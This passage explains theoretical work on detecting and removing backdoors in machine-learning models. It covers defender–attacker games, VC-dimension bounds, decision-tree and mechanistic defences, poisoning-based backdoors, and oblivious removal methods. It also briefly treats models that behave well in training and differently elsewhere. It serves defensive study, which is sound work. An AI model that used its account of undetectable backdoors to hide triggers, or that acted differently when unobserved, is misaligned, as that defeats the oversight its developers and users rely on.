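Suppose *F* consists of password checkers, each of which accepts exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit strings. All strings are equally likely as inputs. The attacker chooses a clean checker that accepts the string *s*. A trigger is then drawn, and it is almost certainly a different string from *s*.

The clean checker rejects this trigger, so the backdoored one must accept it. Since every checker accepts only one string, the backdoored checker must reject *s*. The two checkers therefore differ on two inputs, or about two in a million.

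The defender can raise the alarm whenever the checker accepts the input. A backdoored checker accepts its trigger, whereas a clean one accepts a random input only if that input is *s*, which has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance. The defender therefore loses about one game in a million.

The example also shows why the trigger must be random and the attacker must choose *f* before seeing it. An attacker who saw the trigger first could, in effect, remove an existing backdoor instead of adding one, by choosing a clean checker that accepts *x*\* and a backdoored checker that accepts some other random string. In both cases, the defender would receive a random checker and a random string that the checker almost certainly rejects, and could do no better than guess.

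### How flexibility helps the attacker

Password checkers are easy to defend because the attacker has so few functions to choose from. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The password checkers have a VC dimension of 1 because, for any given string, one checker accepts it and another rejects it, but no checker accepts two strings. A class of lookup tables that can store any answer for each of 1,000 inputs has a VC dimension of 1,000.

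If *d* is the VC dimension, and the defender has unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable probability of winning lies between two bounds:

$$
\max\left(\tfrac12,\,1-15\,d\,\varepsilon\right)\ \le\ \text{best win probability}\ \le\ \max\left(\tfrac12,\,1-\tfrac12(d-1)\,\varepsilon\right)
$$

With *d* = 1,000 and *ε* at one in a million, the best defender loses between about 0.05% and 1.5% of games. If *ε* rises to one in a thousand, an attacker can ensure that no defender does better than guessing. With lookup tables, the attacker does this by filling a table with random answers and then changing the answer for the trigger. The new table looks just as random, so the defender cannot tell which answer was changed.

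The lower bound comes from a strategy that tries to predict what the clean function would have answered:

1. Run the suspect function on about 1/(5*ε*) random inputs. The clean and backdoored functions seldom disagree, so there is at least an 80% chance that all these answers match the clean function's.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the suspicious input from these examples alone.
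3. Repeat with new examples many times, and raise the alarm if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

This works if the class is simple enough for so few examples to determine the answer. Activation-matched fine-tuning relies on similar logic.

The guarantee is weak for large networks because the VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights. If the VC dimension were a billion, the lower bound would guarantee a failure rate below 1% only if the two functions differed on at most one input in 1.5 trillion. Fine-tuning a backdoor into a language model probably changes a larger fraction of its ordinary replies than that.

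### When the defender has limited time

The algorithm behind these bounds takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what an efficient defender can achieve, meaning one whose running time is polynomial in the input size and 1/*δ*. They call a class efficiently defendable if such a defender can reach any desired confidence when *ε* is small enough.

They compared efficient defendability with efficient learnability. A class is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can use labelled examples to produce a function that is very likely to be right on nearly all inputs. This is called PAC learnability, for "probably approximately correct". Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the fast learner in the strategy above.

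The converse is false, because a class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a collection of functions whose answer to each input was chosen at random. Nobody can learn such a function from a reasonable number of examples. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no function that differs from the original only rarely, and the defender wins automatically. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this example is contrived, and they have not found a natural one.

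Boolean circuits, at the other extreme, combine simple operations such as AND and OR and can express any computation of limited length. Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence works for all networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of scrambling, although it could produce networks that are hard to understand for less deliberate reasons.

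#### Reading the mechanism

For decision trees, a defender can succeed without learning anything. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Only one random input in 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, reaches a leaf that requires 17 bits to have particular values. The defender flags the suspicious input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the defender wants 99% confidence, and *ε* is below 10⁻¹⁰. The defender then flags any input that ends at a leaf at depth 17 or more. A tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, and an input reaches each with a probability below 1 in 100,000, so a clean tree causes a false alarm less than 1% of the time.

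To see why the rule catches triggers, let the trigger end at depth *a* in the clean tree and depth *b* in the backdoored one. Both paths together fix at most *a* + *b* bits, and the trees disagree on every input that follows both paths. The share of such inputs cannot exceed *ε*:

$$
2^{-(a+b)}\le\varepsilon<10^{-10}\quad\Rightarrow\quad a+b\ge 34
$$

A random trigger ends at depth 16 or less in the clean tree at least 99% of the time. In the backdoored tree it must then end at depth 18 or more, which sets off the alarm.

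Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it examines how the function computed its answer. This is the closest theoretical counterpart to interpretability, but they found an obstacle to it. They describe a logical formula with a backdoor that responds to a single input. When the inputs are random, every operation in the formula regularly receives every possible combination of values, so a defender who looked for unusual activity in single components would find none. The language-switching backdoors that Lasnier and colleagues studied raise the same concern about real models. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the condition that triggers the backdoor, but nobody knows how to do this for a large network.

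### A suspicious input or a suspicious model

An investigator who examines a downloaded model has no triggered input, so the guarantees from this game do not apply. In the password example, if the attacker picks *s* at random, a clean checker and a backdoored one each accept one random string, so someone who sees only the checker cannot tell which kind it is, however long they study it. Given the trigger, the same person is wrong about once in a million games.

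These results support monitoring a model in use more than certifying it beforehand. Monitoring is enough if the defender can block the reply in time and the attacker cannot replace the model after a failed attempt. It does not help a company decide whether to install the model.

Christiano and colleagues were also interested in models that learn by themselves to cooperate in training and behave differently elsewhere. The game fits this case poorly because nobody draws the trigger at random. They also doubt that learning-based defences would help, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could detect the part of the network that identifies when the model is no longer in training.

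### Backdoors from poisoned data

The attackers in these theorems are much more powerful than someone who publishes poisoned web pages, because they choose the function directly or control the random numbers used in training. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that backdoors from poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense.

In a related result, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct any secret trigger rule that an attacker can plant by poisoning the training data. The attacker teaches the rule to a model using *m* examples, each labelled as a trigger or not. If the attack succeeds, the model can tell triggers from other inputs, so it has learned the rule from those examples. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender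 with *m* labelled examples of the same kind could learn the rule by running the same training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

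The theorem is only about reconstructing the attacker's secret rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, for example from an earlier attack. If the backdoor entered during pre-training, repeating the attacker's procedure could mean training the whole model again. The proof does not cover attackers who edit the weights, as in Microsoft's Lazarus experiments, or who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to the secret rule.

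*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) studies poisoning in the training data. It finds that a learning problem is more vulnerable the more room a model has to memorise extra answers without harming its normal performance. Under certain assumptions, learning a model that resists backdoors is equivalent to finding and deleting the poisoned examples. Adversarial training can reveal the presence of poisoned examples if the data contains enough of them. A developer with the training data could use this result, but someone who has only the finished model could not.

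### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Cohen thought that precise removal generally requires precise detection, because otherwise nobody knows what to remove. One exception he mentioned is deleting every file written after a certain date, which removes any virus that arrived later but also many other files.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, look for less destructive exceptions. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. It builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program *P* adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, meaning that it keeps only the last two digits, but is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, choose a random number *u* and compute

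$$
P\bigl(P(x+u)+P(y-u)\bigr)
$$

For 17 + 25 with *u* = 60, the inner results are 77 and 65, and their sum gives 42, the correct answer. The user never runs *P* on 17 + 25, so it does not matter if *P* is wrong there. The chance that any of the three steps goes wrong is below 45%, so repeating the calculation with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right result.

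An attacker would not scatter errors at random, so Goldwasser and colleagues developed methods that tolerate errors in chosen places. One method is for models that predict a number when the true relationship is close to linear. To get a prediction for a suspicious input *x*\*, it picks two other points on a line through *x*\* so that each, taken alone, is a typical random input. Even a backdoored model has to be accurate on such inputs to pass an ordinary test. The method then extends the line through the model's answers at those points to *x*\*, repeats this with other pairs, and takes the median of the resulting predictions.

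Suppose *x*\* is at position 0 on the line, and the model outputs 14 at position 4 and 16 at position 5. The line through these points gives 6 at position 0, regardless of what the model outputs there. But if the two outputs had each been off by 0.1, at 14.1 and 15.9, the result would have been 6.9, an error of 0.9. In general, the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of input variables, although a refined version of the method does somewhat better if the noise in the true data is harmless.

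The defender doesn't need the weights or any knowledge of the attack, and can check the model's average accuracy on a few random examples. Another method produces an entire clean model when the true answers have a suitably simple structure, such as that of a shallow decision tree. Both methods guarantee that the output is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the distribution of inputs but draw the trigger at random. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose any trigger but give it no control over the task, which must be simple. This assumption about the task makes removal possible, but it is hard to meet for a language model. A request for a login page, for example, has many acceptable replies, and there is no known way to split it into random requests whose answers combine into the right program.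 Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real models.
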